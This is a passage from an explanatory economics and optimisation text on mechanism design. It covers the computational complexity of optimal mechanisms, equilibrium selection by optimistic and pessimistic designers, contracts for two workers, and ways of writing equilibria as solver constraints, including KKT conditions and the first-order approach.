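Payments are not allowed, and the designer wants the largest total value. Ideally, type B would get outcome 1 and type A would get outcome 3, for an average of 6. But type A would then claim to be B to get 1 instead of 0. The best deterministic mechanism gives type A outcome 2, which lowers the average to 5. A randomised mechanism can give type A outcomes 2 and 3 with probability 1/2 each. Type A then expects 1, the same as from lying, and the average rises to 5.5.

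A deterministic mechanism must set every probability x(o | t) to 0 or 1, which turns the linear program into an integer program. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best deterministic mechanism without payments is NP-complete, even with two agents and total welfare as the objective. NP-complete problems are among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The result holds whether honest reporting must be each agent's best choice whatever the others report, or only when the others are honest.

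Their proof for the stricter requirement starts from the problem of finding a large set of points in a network with no two joined by a line, which is already known to be hard. They make each agent's type a point in the network. If both agents report the same point, the mechanism can pick a good outcome, worth 2 to each, or a poor one, worth 1 to each. If they report two joined points, the welfare target forces an outcome worth a huge amount to one agent and only 1 to the other. If both of those points had the good outcome, the agent who gets 1 could match the other's report and get 2. The points with good outcomes must therefore have no lines between them, so a designer who wants as many good outcomes as possible has to solve the network problem.

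Payments make the deterministic problem easy when the objective is welfare, as Conitzer and Sandholm showed in *Automated mechanism design* (2003). The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism solves this case by picking the outcome with the highest total reported value and charging each agent the loss that their presence causes the others. With a general objective, the deterministic problem remains NP-complete with payments, even for a single agent. It is also NP-complete for some revenue-seeking designers, as they found in *Self-interested automated mechanism design and implications for optimal combinatorial auctions* (2004). In all these settings, linear programming finds the best randomised mechanism in polynomial time for any fixed number of agents.

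Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, lists a case that these results leave unsettled. Even for two agents, it is not known whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find the deterministic mechanism that maximises welfare when payments must sum to zero, no agent may do worse than by staying out, and honesty must be best whatever the others report. Approximation doesn't always help either. *Complexity of Auctions with Interdependence* (2026) shows that, in auctions where a bidder's value depends on other bidders' information, for any given factor, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a deterministic truthful rule within that factor of the best unless P = NP.

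The method has also worked in practice on small problems. In their first experiments, reported in *Applications of Automated Mechanism Design*, Conitzer and Sandholm used a commercial solver to reproduce the revenue-maximising auction that Myerson had derived by hand and to produce new mechanisms for settling divorce disputes.

### Where the shortcut fails

The revelation principle assumes that the designer can use the honest version of any mechanism. This assumption fails in the auction between two people who disagree. In the honest version of its fairest design, h = 0 and k = 1, the winner pays a third of the loser's type plus 1/6. But the designer can choose only h and k, and no choice of them adds a fixed 1/6 to a payment. Vorobeychik and colleagues found that the only honest auction in the family has twice the optimal gap, so a designer who searched only honest rules would miss the best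 one. Other restrictions can make the computation harder. Gan and colleagues found that some versions of the problem are hard even to approximate when the principal must offer a single contract or menu instead of tailoring the terms to each report.

Another obstacle is that the linear program is efficient only relative to the size of the mechanism's table, which may be too large to write down. A direct mechanism needs an entry for every combination of reports, so ten agents with ten types each require ten billion entries. Even a single agent can have too many types to list. A bidder who might place either of two values on each of 30 goods has more than a billion types.

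Reporting a type can also be difficult for the agents. In an auction with a rising price, bidders only have to say whether they are still interested, which people may find easier than naming an exact value, according to Brown University's notes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes direct mechanisms as a tool for analysis, whose solution the researcher translates back into a more realistic institution. The translation has to preserve what each agent knows when acting. For instance, Myerson's best trading plan works only if neither trader hears the other's report before making their own. A seller with value 0 who had heard the buyer report 100 could get 50 by being honest, but 5/6 × 80, or about 67, by claiming 80.

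The proof also requires a single designer. *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2025) shows that when several designers compete for the same agents, a designer can gain by privately telling different agents different things about how the mechanism works. Such private disclosures can produce equilibrium outcomes that standard mechanisms cannot.

Even with one designer and no restrictions, the inequalities guarantee only that honesty is an equilibrium, and other equilibria may exist. In Myerson's best plan, the seller always claims 80 and the buyer is honest in another equilibrium, which cuts the chance of a trade from 2/3 to 5/12.

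### Truthful mechanisms that have to optimise

A designer who can't solve for the best truthful mechanism can search within a family whose members are all truthful. One such family, the affine maximisers, generalises the VCG mechanism. The designer gives each agent a positive weight wᵢ and each outcome a boost b(o), and the mechanism picks the outcome o* that maximises

Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ(o) + b(o),

where vᵢ(o) is the value that agent i reports for outcome o. Let Cᵢ be the highest value this sum could reach if agent i's term were left out. Agent i pays Cᵢ minus what the other terms add up to at o*, all divided by wᵢ. An honest agent's payoff is then the maximised sum minus Cᵢ, divided by wᵢ. The agent's report cannot change Cᵢ, so the agent wants the sum, computed with their true values, to be as large as possible. Honesty achieves this, whatever the weights and boosts.

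The incentive constraints now hold automatically, but choosing the weights and boosts is a two-level problem again. Suppose the buyer whose value is 1 or 3 has a weight of 1, and the outcome "no sale" has a boost b. The mechanism sells if the reported value is at least b, and the buyer pays b, so the boost acts as a minimum price. Average revenue is b up to b = 1, then b/2 up to b = 3, and 0 beyond that. It drops from 1 to 1/2 just above b = 1 because the inner problem switches to "no sale" for the low type.

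Curry, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings*, study this problem when the mechanism makes a sequence of decisions. They call the leader, who sets the weights and boosts, and the follower, who maximises the weighted sum, "notional" because the designer plays both roles. The designer may want revenue, but the inner step must maximise the weighted sum to keep the mechanism truthful. The researchers prove that if the agents' values have a continuous distribution, averaging smooths out jumps like the one above, and expected revenue is differentiable almost everywhere. In their experiments with sequential auctions and task scheduling, the mechanisms they found outperformed VCG.

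Restricting the search to affine maximisers can rule out better mechanisms, but under some conditions it does not. Curry and colleagues cite a 1979 theorem by Kevin Roberts showing that, if there are at least three outcomes and agents may place any values on them, affine maximisers are the only rules for which payments can make honest reporting each agent's best choice whatever the others report.

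## Which equilibrium should the designer plan for when the rules allow several?

Adding a cancellation clause to the service contract created an equilibrium with High quality and a purchase, but left the one with Low quality and no purchase in place. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, points out that truthful mechanisms can have the same problem, even if honesty is best whatever the others do. Suppose that in a second-price auction, one bidder values the item at 10 but bids 0, and another values it at 4 but bids 20. The second bidder wins and pays nothing. The first would have to pay 20 to win, so neither gains by changing their own bid, and the item goes to the bidder who values it less.

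When E(θ) contains several equilibria, W(θ, s) can take several values for the same rules. The designer can't compare two designs without some assumption about which equilibrium the agents will play.

### Planning for the best or the worst

An optimistic designer assumes that the agents will play the equilibrium that is best for the designer, and a pessimistic designer assumes that they will play the worst. Their problems are:

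- optimistic: maximise, over θ ∈ Θ, the largest value of W(θ, s) among the plays s in E(θ);
- pessimistic: maximise, over θ ∈ Θ, the smallest value of W(θ, s) among the plays s in E(θ).

The optimistic problem is the same as the designer's original program, because picking θ and then the best s in E(θ) amounts to picking the best pair. The pessimistic problem doesn't reduce to a single maximisation in this way, because it maximises W over θ but minimises it over s. It also makes side conditions stricter. If a regulator has to keep emissions below a limit, a regulator planning optimistically needs one good equilibrium that meets it. In the standard pessimistic definition, which Kleinert, Labbé and colleagues give in *A Survey on Mixed-Integer Programming Techniques in Bilevel Optimization*, every possible response has to meet the limit.

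Economists similarly distinguish partial from full implementation. A mechanism partially implements a goal if at least one of its equilibria achieves it. Full implementation, as defined in Maskin's 2007 Nobel lecture, requires the set of equilibrium outcomes to coincide with the set of desirable outcomes. The incentive constraints of a truthful mechanism secure only partial implementation. A pessimistic designer accepts a mechanism with several equilibria if the worst of them is good enough, which is slightly different from requiring full implementation.

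### Two workers and a bonus

A firm employs two workers on a project and can't observe their effort. Working costs a worker 1. The project succeeds with probability 0.2 if neither works, 0.4 if one does and 0.9 if both do. Success is worth 20 to the firm, which can promise each worker a bonus payable only if the project succeeds.

A worker whose colleague works can raise the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.9 by working too, so a bonus b makes effort worthwhile if 0.5b ≥ 1, or b ≥ 2. With bonuses of 2 each, joint work is an equilibrium, and the firm expects to pay 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. An optimist would choose this contract. But a worker whose colleague shirks can raise the chance only from 0.2 to 0.4, so effort is worthwhile only if the bonus is at least 5. With bonuses of 2, joint shirking is therefore also an equilibrium.

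To rule it out, the firm has to offer at least one worker a bonus above 5, so that this worker strictly prefers to work whatever the colleague does. The colleague can count on this and needs only a bonus above 2. The expected cost therefore exceeds 0.9 × (5 + 2) = 6.3. The firm can get as close to 6.3 as it likes, so there is no cheapest contract.

| Bonuses | Equilibria without randomising | Firm's best profit | Firm's worst profit |
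|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Both shirk | 4 | 4 |
| 1.99 and 1.99 | Both shirk | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| 2 and 2 | Both work; both shirk | 14.40 | 3.20 |
| 5 and 2 | Both work; only the first works; both shirk | 11.70 | 2.60 |
| 5.01 and 2.01 | Both work | 11.68 | 11.68 |

If the workers shirk under the optimist's contract, the firm does worse than if it had offered no bonus at all.

The pessimist's contract treats identical workers differently. Equal bonuses would have to exceed 5 each, at an expected cost above 9. In *Incentives and Discrimination* (2003, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2004), Winter proved that the cheapest way to secure effort pays every worker a different amount exactly when the project has increasing returns, meaning that each additional worker raises the chance of success by more than the one before. Hatakeyama (2025), in a paper of the same title, gives a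 general formula for the bonuses. With the workers arranged in a line, each one's bonus is their cost of effort divided by the increase in the chance of success that they bring when everyone ahead of them works and everyone behind them shirks. Here that gives 1/0.2 = 5 and 1/0.5 = 2.

Tiny differences in workers' costs can determine how their rewards are ranked. In lecture slides with the same title as the paper, Winter (2024) considers three workers whose costs of effort are 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002. Each worker's task succeeds for certain with effort and half the time without it, and the project succeeds only if all three tasks do. The optimal rewards are about 8, 4 and 2, with the largest going to the worker with the lowest cost.

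The optimist's cost differs from the pessimist's because the two workers' efforts reinforce each other. Suppose instead that the first worker's effort raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.7, and the second's raises it only to 0.9. Each worker then gains least from effort when the other works, so any bonus even slightly above the minimum needed to sustain joint work also rules out every other equilibrium.

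A firm may be able to remove the gap by reorganising the work. In one of Hatakeyama's examples, a project needs an analysis and a report, and its chance of success equals the completed share of whichever task is further behind. If Alice does the analysis and Bob writes the report, one person's effort achieves nothing without the other's, so no bonus can rule out joint shirking. If each does half of both tasks, one person's effort raises the chance from 0 to 1/2 and the second person's raises it to 1. A bonus of just over twice the cost of effort then makes working each person's best choice whatever the other does. Hatakeyama proves that a firm free to choose the technology in this way, within a broad class, would pay identical workers equally.

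### Why the pessimist may have no best design

In the table, the worst profit rises from 2.60 to 11.68 when the firm adds a cent to each bonus. With bonuses of exactly 5 and 2, the first worker is indifferent between working alone and shirking, and so may shirk.

The same thing can happen in any game with continuous payoffs. Suppose a sequence of designs approaches θ, and their equilibria approach some play s. Then s is an equilibrium under θ, because weak inequalities still hold in the limit. But θ may also have equilibria that none of the earlier designs had. An optimistic designer can ignore these extra equilibria, so an optimistic optimum exists when the sets of designs and plays are closed and bounded. For a pessimistic designer, one of them may be the new worst case, so the value can drop at θ.

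An optimist's value can jump too. It falls from 14.40 to 3.20 when the bonuses drop from 2 to 1.99, because joint work stops being an equilibrium. But the optimist can choose bonuses of exactly 2, where the value is still 14.40.

*A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (Stein and Zemkoho, 2026) gives an example with a single follower. The leader picks x between −1/2 and 1 to make x + y small, and the follower then picks y between 0 and 1 to make xy small. If x is negative, the follower picks y = 1, so x + y is at least 1/2. If x is positive, the follower picks y = 0, so x + y equals x. At x = 0, every y is equally good for the follower, and a pessimistic leader expects y = 1, for a total of 1. The pessimist therefore wants the smallest positive x, which doesn't exist, while an optimist picks x = 0 and expects a total of 0.

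In practice a designer can stop slightly short of the limit. If the firm pays in whole cents, bonuses of 5.01 and 2.01 are the cheapest that work. Theorists often count the limit itself as achievable. *Adversarial Elicitation* (2026) does so in a model where the designer's value is the best that any mechanism can guarantee across its equilibria. Rounding ensures that an optimal scheme exists, but the value is still very sensitive to small errors near the limit. A firm that slightly underestimates the cost of effort could offer 5.01 and 2.01 and still leave joint shirking as an equilibrium.

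### Can the designer recommend the good equilibrium?

Optimism is the more popular assumption in bilevel optimisation, according to Stein and Zemkoho. The usual defence is that no agent gains by deviating alone from an equilibrium the designer has announced. With bonuses of 2 each, the workers also do better if both work than if both shirk, since joint work gives each of them 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 and joint shirking gives 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If they can talk and change their actions together, they will leave the shirking equilibrium. According to Winter's slides, equal bonuses at the optimist's level are enough when the equilibrium must withstand deviations by groups as well as individuals.

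But an announcement doesn't bind anyone. A worker will follow the recommendation only if confident enough that the colleague will too. If the colleague works with probability q, effort raises the chance of success by 0.2 + 0.3q on average, so a worker with bonus b works if b(0.2 + 0.3q) ≥ 1. At b = 2 this requires q = 1, so any doubt makes shirking the better choice. A bonus of 2.50 lowers the required confidence to 2/3, and a bonus of about 2.86 lowers it to 1/2.

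Stein and Zemkoho mention models of partial cooperation, which assign weights to the best and worst cases. If we read the weight β on the best case as the probability that the workers follow the recommendation, the contract with bonuses of 2 earns 14.4β + 3.2(1 − β) on average. This beats the pessimist's 11.7 only if β exceeds about 0.76. The firm therefore needs evidence about how its workers coordinate, which it can't get from the fact that joint work is an equilibrium. A worker with a long record of successful projects with the same colleague has more reason to expect joint work than a new recruit does.

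Some researchers avoid the choice by fixing a selection rule in advance. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026), for example, evaluates each design at a unique approximate equilibrium selected by maximum entropy, but agents in the real game still need a reason to play that equilibrium. For an optimistic designer, finding the best equilibrium to recommend can also be computationally hard.

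### Goals that every equilibrium can meet

Sometimes no mechanism can rule out the bad equilibria. In the biblical story of Solomon's judgment, two women, here called Anna and Beth, claim the same child. Both know who the mother is, but Solomon doesn't. He can give the child to Anna, give it to Beth or have it killed. Each woman's first choice is to get the child herself. The mother's second choice is for the other woman to have the child, while the impostor's is for it to be killed.

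Suppose a mechanism has an equilibrium that gives Anna the child when Anna is the mother. Now suppose Beth is the mother and both women use the same strategies. Anna still gets her favourite outcome, so she has no reason to deviate. When Anna was the mother, Beth ranked this outcome last, so she would have deviated if doing so led to either of the other outcomes. Beth therefore can't change the outcome, and the strategies are still an equilibrium, which now gives the child to the wrong woman.

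Maskin turned this reasoning into a general condition, now called Maskin monotonicity. Suppose a rule selects an outcome in one state, and in a second state no alternative has risen above that outcome in anyone's ranking. Then the rule must select the outcome in the second state too. Every rule that a mechanism can fully implement in Nash equilibrium satisfies this condition, because nobody has a new reason to deviate in the second state. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025) restates the condition for rules that select a single outcome. If the right outcome changes between two states, there must be a "whistle-blower", someone who now strictly prefers an alternative they previously ranked no higher than the old outcome. The mechanism can break up the old equilibrium by offering this person the alternative as a reward, but in Solomon's case no such person exists.

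The converse needs an extra condition. In *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999), Maskin proved that, with at least three people, a mechanism can fully implement any monotonic rule that also satisfies "no veto power", which requires the rule to accept an outcome whenever all or all but one of them rank it first. Benoît and Ok (2008), in *Nash implementation without no-veto power*, showed that this second condition is unnecessary if the mechanism may use lotteries or hand out awards, neither of which occurs in equilibrium.

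Two-person problems are harder. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) cites a proof that no efficient and symmetric bargaining solution can have a full Nash implementation. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) gives a short argument for part of the difficulty. Suppose two people have to divide a dollar, the goal counts every complete division as equally good, and a game has one equilibrium that gives everything to the first person and another that gives everything to the second. If each person plays their strategy from the equilibrium in which they win, each faces an opponent against whom the best possible payoff is 0. Both get 0 and neither can do better alone, so this outcome is also an equilibrium, and the dollar is wasted.

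Designers can avoid some of these limits by changing what they count as an equilibrium or as success. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, mechanisms with several stages can implement some non-monotonic rules if the agents reason backward, as Stackelberg's leader does. Another approach accepts an outcome arbitrarily close to the goal. Both are forms of full implementation, but the first relies on stronger assumptions about how agents reason.

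### Lowering the cost of a guarantee

The 6.3 that the firm has to exceed is the cost of a guarantee when both workers can see both contracts. Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020), in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, showed that private offers are cheaper. Adapted to the two workers here, their scheme works as follows:

1. The firm secretly draws a whole number from 1 to 10. It gives that number to one worker, chosen at random, and the next number up to the other.
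2. A worker with number 1 gets a bonus just above 5, and a worker with number 11 gets one just above 2. Everyone else gets just above 1/0.35, or about 2.86.
3. Each worker learns only their own number and bonus.

A worker with number 1 works whatever the colleague does. A worker with number 2 knows that the colleague is equally likely to have 1 or 3, and that a colleague with 1 will work. Effort therefore raises the chance of success by at least (0.2 + 0.5)/2 = 0.35 on average, so the bonus is enough to make this worker work. The same reasoning applies to number 3, and so on up to 11. The only equilibrium is for both to work, and the expected cost is just above 5.26. Drawing from a longer list of numbers lowers the cost towards 5.14, and both workers almost always get the same bonus.

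The saving depends on keeping the contracts secret. Halac and colleagues found that if workers can show each other their contracts, the firm can do no better than with public offers.

The worst case is also easy to find in this example. When more effort by one player makes effort more attractive to the others, the game has a lowest and a highest equilibrium, so a pessimistic designer has to check only the lowest. *Robust Network Targeting with Multiple Nash Equilibria* (2024) uses this property to find the least favourable equilibrium selection when a planner decides whom to treat in a network.

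*Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025) describes a weaker guarantee for some contracts, called the "doubling lemma". Doubling every payment, and adding a little more, ensures that every equilibrium reaches at least half the reward of the original contract's equilibrium. The lemma doesn't extend to efforts that reinforce each other as strongly as the two workers' efforts do. If their bonuses are doubled to just over 4, both shirking is still an equilibrium, and its success probability of 0.2 is less than half of the original equilibrium's 0.9.

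### Computing the worst case and measuring the ambiguity

Researchers have generally regarded pessimistic problems as harder to solve than optimistic ones. For a class of problems with one follower, Stein and Zemkoho found a way to write the pessimistic problem as an ordinary single-level program. The leader minimises an objective function, so the worst response is the one that maximises this function among the follower's optimal responses. They replace that maximisation with its dual, a minimisation that has the same value and a variable for each constraint. One of these variables, w, corresponds to the constraint that the follower's response be optimal. Because the leader is also minimising, the two minimisations can be combined into one. The same method doesn't work for the optimistic problem, where the choice among responses is already a minimisation and its dual would be a maximisation.

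The method requires the follower's problem to be convex and the leader's cost to be concave in the response. The two workers' game doesn't fit because its equilibria are separate points, not the solutions of one convex problem. If every function is linear, the result is a nonconvex quadratic program. In Stein and Zemkoho's tests on a selection of problems, the new form performed better overall than existing global methods. But if the original problem has no optimum, neither does the new form. In the example where the leader wants the smallest positive x, the price w has to be at least 1/x, so it grows without limit as x approaches 0. The standard second-order test for confirming a local optimum also fails at every candidate solution.

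Yu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for Implementation Risk in Bilevel Decision Problems*, measures how much the choice between optimism and pessimism matters. The "ambiguity premium" of a design is the difference between the leader's best and worst values when the follower may choose any response within a tolerance ε of optimal. Yu suggests reporting it beside each design's best-case value so that a planner can weigh one against the other. If we apply this measure to the two workers with ε = 0, the premium is 11.2 for bonuses of 2 each and 0 for bonuses of 5.01 and 2.01. The best-case profit is about 2.7 lower under the second contract.

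With a positive tolerance, the premium can be large even if the follower has only one optimal response. Stackelberg's leader makes 6 units and expects the follower to make 3. A follower who makes r units instead loses (r − 3)² in profit. If the follower accepts losses of up to 0.25, which is less than 3 per cent of its profit of 9, it might make anywhere from 2.5 to 3.5 units, so the leader's profit could be anywhere from 15 to 21. Yu proves that when the follower's loss grows at least as fast as the square of the deviation, the premium is at most proportional to the square root of the tolerance ε. Cutting the tolerance to a quarter therefore only halves this bound.

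## How is an equilibrium written as constraints that a solver can handle?

A numerical solver works with a finite list of variables, equations and inequalities. The condition s ∈ E(θ) stands for infinitely many inequalities when agents choose prices or quantities from a continuous range. A designer who can pick any rules may be able to use the revelation principle instead, but a government that can only set a tax rate can't. It needs a finite set of conditions that hold at the equilibria and nowhere else.

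Suppose the two firms in Stackelberg's market choose their outputs at the same time, and a government taxes every unit they sell at a rate θ. The price is still 12 minus total output. Firm 1 has no production costs, and firm 2's are 3.2 per unit. The government wants to maximise its revenue, θ(q₁ + q₂).

### First-order conditions for every agent

Firm 2 earns q₂(8.8 − θ − q₁ − q₂), so extra output changes its profit at the rate 8.8 − θ − q₁ − 2q₂. If the firm produces anything, this rate must be zero, because otherwise a slightly higher or lower output would be better. If it produces nothing, the rate can also be negative, since output can't fall any further. Let λ₂ be the amount by which the rate falls short of zero. Then

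8.8 − θ − q₁ − 2q₂ + λ₂ = 0, with q₂ ≥ 0, λ₂ ≥ 0 and q₂λ₂ = 0.

These are the firm's Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, and λ₂ is the multiplier on the constraint q₂ ≥ 0. The last three form a complementarity condition, which means that q₂ and λ₂ are both nonnegative and at least one of them is zero. Firm 1 has the same conditions with 12 in place of 8.8 and the two outputs swapped. Combining both sets gives a system whose solutions are the equilibria, and the government then optimises over θ, the outputs and the multipliers together.

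In general, suppose agent i has constraints gᵢⱼ(θ, sᵢ) ≤ 0, numbered by j. The stacked system requires, for every agent,

∇uᵢ = Σⱼ λᵢⱼ∇gᵢⱼ, with λᵢⱼ ≥ 0, gᵢⱼ ≤ 0 and λᵢⱼgᵢⱼ = 0 for every j,

where the gradients are with respect to the agent's own strategy.

### Other ways to write the same condition

A variational inequality puts all the agents' conditions into one statement. Let F(θ, s) list the negatives of the agents' marginal payoffs, and let S be the set of allowed plays. An equilibrium s must satisfy

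F(θ, s)·(r − s) ≥ 0 for every r in S,

so that no agent gains, to first order, by moving towards another allowed strategy. This form helps in finding out how many equilibria there are. As Wang explains, there is exactly one if F is strongly monotone, which means that (F(s) − F(r))·(s − r) is at least some positive constant times the squared distance between s and r. For the two firms, this product equals d₁² + d₂² + (d₁ + d₂)², where d₁ and d₂ are the differences in their outputs. Every tax therefore has a single equilibrium, and the government doesn't have to choose between optimism and pessimism.

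The Fischer-Burmeister function, φ(a, b) = √(a² + b²) − a − b, turns a complementarity condition into the single equation φ(a, b) = 0, which holds exactly when a and b are non-negative and at least one of them is zero. But the function has a kink where both are zero, so methods that need smooth equations can fail there.

The value-function form compares each agent's payoff with the best one available:

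uᵢ(θ, s) ≥ Vᵢ(θ, s₋ᵢ),

where Vᵢ is the highest payoff that agent i could get against the others' strategies. This is just the definition of an equilibrium, so it is always exact. The difficulty is that Vᵢ seldom has a formula, and computing one value of it means solving the agent's problem.

If a single agent minimises a linear cost under linear constraints, duality can replace V. Every feasible solution of the dual problem gives a lower bound on the agent's cost, and the highest such bound equals the lowest cost. Requiring the cost to be no higher than a dual bound therefore ensures that the agent's choice is optimal. Schmidt and Beck note that this one inequality replaces all the complementarity conditions, but it contains products of the leader's variables and the dual variables.

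| Form | Exact if | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| KKT conditions | Each agent's problem is convex and smooth, and its constraints are regular | Either-or conditions |
| Variational inequality | Each agent's problem is convex, with smooth payoffs | One inequality for every allowed play |
| Strong duality | The agent's problem is linear, or convex with a dual of equal value | Products of unknowns |
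| Value function | Always | V seldom has a formula and usually has kinks |

An agent's problem is convex if the payoff is concave in the agent's own strategy and the allowed strategies form a convex set. Regularity depends on how the constraints are written. The usual requirement is Slater's condition, which requires that some allowed strategy satisfy every nonlinear inequality strictly.

Schmidt and Beck give an example that lacks only regularity. A leader minimises (x − 1)² + y², and the follower minimises x²y subject to y² ≤ 0. The follower can only choose y = 0, so the leader's best choice is x = 1, which gives an objective value of 0. But the follower's KKT conditions include x² + 2λy = 0, which at y = 0 forces x to be 0. A solver would return x = 0, with an objective value of 1. Writing the follower's constraint as y = 0 removes the error.

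Even when Slater's condition holds, the equivalence covers only global optima. In another of Schmidt and Beck's examples, a point is a local optimum of the KKT form but not of the original problem. The follower's problem has several valid multipliers at that point. For some of them, the KKT form has no better point nearby, even though the original problem has better pairs of leader and follower decisions nearby.

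### Why ordinary solvers struggle with the result

Each complementarity condition allows two cases, so m conditions divide the feasible set into up to 2ᵐ pieces. The tax problem has two conditions, so it has four cases.

| Who produces | Taxes | Best tax | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms | Up to 5.6 | 5.2 | 18.03 |
| Only firm 1 | 5.6 to 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Only firm 2 | None | – | – |
| Neither | 12 or more | Any | 0 |

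Revenue has two peaks, one on each side of the tax at which firm 2 shuts down. A solver that improves its answer in small steps will stop at 6 if it starts with a slightly higher tax, and nothing near that point indicates that 5.2 is better. Here we can check every case by hand, but 40 complementarity conditions would allow about a trillion cases.

The pieces may not touch, even when every function in the problem is linear. In the linear example where ignoring the follower's aims left the leader with a loss of 21 instead of the expected 3, the follower responds to x by setting y to the smaller of 2x and 6 − x. The leader must also satisfy 5y − x ≤ 12.5, which splits its choices of x into two intervals, one from about 0.43 to 1.39 and the other from about 2.92 to 5.57.

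The difficulties also arise near a single point. Solvers for smooth problems use the gradients of the constraints to determine which small moves are possible. They typically require the Mangasarian-Fromovitz condition, which says that some direction loosens every binding inequality at once, to first order. Suppose a complementarity condition is written as a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 and ab ≤ 0. At a = 0 and b = 2, the first and third inequalities bind. Loosening the first means raising a, but this makes ab positive. At a = b = 0, the gradient of ab is zero, so no direction loosens the third inequality to first order. The condition therefore fails at every feasible point. Pozharskiy, Pacaud and colleagues (2026) point out in *CCOpt* that the solver's own multipliers are then unbounded and standard methods become inefficient.

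An optimum is also harder to recognise. At a tax of 5.6, both q₂ and λ₂ are zero. Revenue there is 17.92 and rises whether the tax goes up or down, so the point is a local minimum. Yet it passes a test called weak stationarity, which checks for improvements only while both members of such a pair stay at zero. Holding q₂ and λ₂ at zero fixes the tax at 5.6, so the test shows no improvement. Strong stationarity also allows either member to rise, and the point fails that test. Pozharskiy and colleagues describe five tests of this kind, which all give the same result when no pair has two zeros.

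### Mirrlees's example

All of these difficulties arise even when the first-order conditions describe the agents correctly. If an agent's payoff has several peaks, the conditions describe the wrong problem. The economist James Mirrlees showed this in work from 1975 with an example that Bai, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Directional first order approach for a class of bilevel programs*, examine again. The designer chooses x to minimise

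(x − 2)² + (y − 1)²,

while the agent chooses y to maximise

x·exp(−(y + 1)²) + exp(−(y − 1)²).

The agent's payoff has one peak near y = −1, with height roughly x, and another near y = 1, with height roughly 1. The designer wants x near 2 and y near 1, but raising x makes the peak near y = −1 more attractive to the agent.

Setting the derivative of the agent's payoff to zero and rearranging gives

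x = e⁴ʸ(1 − y)/(1 + y).

The designer's cost is lowest on this curve at x ≈ 1.99 and y ≈ 0.895, where it is about 0.011. But at x = 1.99 the agent's derivative is zero at three values of y. One, near 0.36, is a local minimum of the agent's payoff. The other two are local maxima, and the agent gets about 1.04 at 0.895 and about 2.01 at −0.98. The agent therefore chooses −0.98, and the designer's cost is about 3.92.

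The true optimum is x = 1, where the agent's payoff is symmetric in y and the agent is indifferent between 0.957 and −0.957. An optimistic designer expects 0.957, which gives a loss of about 1.002. Reducing x keeps the agent at the right-hand peak but raises the loss because x moves further from 2. If x is larger than 1, the agent switches to the left-hand peak and the loss is at least 3.8. A pessimistic designer expects −0.957 at x = 1, so has no best choice and can only approach 1 from below.

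A solver using the first-order conditions would move away from the true optimum even if it started there, because the curve continues smoothly past x = 1 and the designer's objective keeps improving along it. The value-function form excludes the false solution, because 1.04 is less than 2.01. However, the optimum is at x = 1, where the two peaks are equally high and V has a kink.

### When the first-order approach works for contracts

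In contract theory, where wages depend on output because the employer can't observe effort, replacing "this effort is best for the agent" with "the agent's payoff has zero slope at this effort" is known as the first-order approach. Rogerson (1985), in *The First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, called it generally invalid and gave two conditions that together make it valid:

- Monotone likelihood ratio: the higher the output, the more strongly it points to high effort. This makes the optimal wage rise with output.
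- Convexity of the distribution function: for any output level, the probability of falling short of it is convex in effort. Each extra bit of effort therefore reduces that probability by no more than the one before.

A wage that never falls as output rises amounts to a series of small bonuses for passing successive output thresholds. Under the convexity condition, the chance of passing each threshold is concave in effort, so the agent's expected utility from pay is concave too. It remains concave after we subtract a convex cost of effort. A concave function reaches its maximum wherever its slope is zero, so any effort that meets this condition is optimal for the agent.

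The convexity condition excludes some ordinary cases. If output is normally distributed around the agent's effort, the chance of reaching a high target rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. With a bonus for reaching the target, the agent's expected payoff can then have two peaks, one at almost no effort and one at high effort. Jewitt (1988), in *Justifying the First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, argued that the condition is unsatisfactory, and that Rogerson's pair of conditions doesn't work if the employer observes more than one relevant measure. Jewitt's alternative conditions depend on the shape of the wage, and can fail for managers paid in stock options.

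Azevedo and Wolff (2025), in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, found that the approach works much more widely than these conditions suggest, provided that the agent has good enough outside options. In one of their examples, output is normal with a standard deviation of $50,000, and the agent has logarithmic utility and $50,000 of initial wealth. The approach fails when the agent's outside option is worth −$1,000, but it works at every positive value they show, up to $50,000.

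With such a poor outside option, the employer pays nothing unless output is high, and the agent may do better by giving up entirely. A better outside option forces the employer to start paying at lower outputs, which removes the second peak. Azevedo and Wolff prove this for sufficiently good outside options, given enough risk aversion and a condition on the probabilities of low output. In their 25 numerical specifications, failures occurred only at low outside options, except in cases with a heavy-tailed distribution, which they included because it violates their assumptions.

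### Repairing the conditions when they fail

Azevedo and Wolff also give an algorithm that doesn't need the approach to be valid:

1. Solve the problem using only the first-order condition.
2. Find the agent's best response to the resulting contract.
3. If it beats the intended effort, add an inequality that makes the intended effort at least as good, and solve again.

Each run took between 3 and 14 milliseconds in their benchmarks, although they can't guarantee that the procedure stops.

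The same idea works well on Mirrlees's example. The false solution is x = 1.99, and the agent's best reply to it is −0.98. If we require the agent's payoff at y to be at least the payoff at −0.98, the solution moves to about x = 1.0004. The agent would still choose the left-hand peak there, so the designer's real cost is about 4.8 rather than 1. Adding a constraint for the new best reply brings x to 1 within rounding. Because so small an error in x can raise the cost almost fivefold, a cautious designer would settle for 0.99, where the cost is about 1.02.

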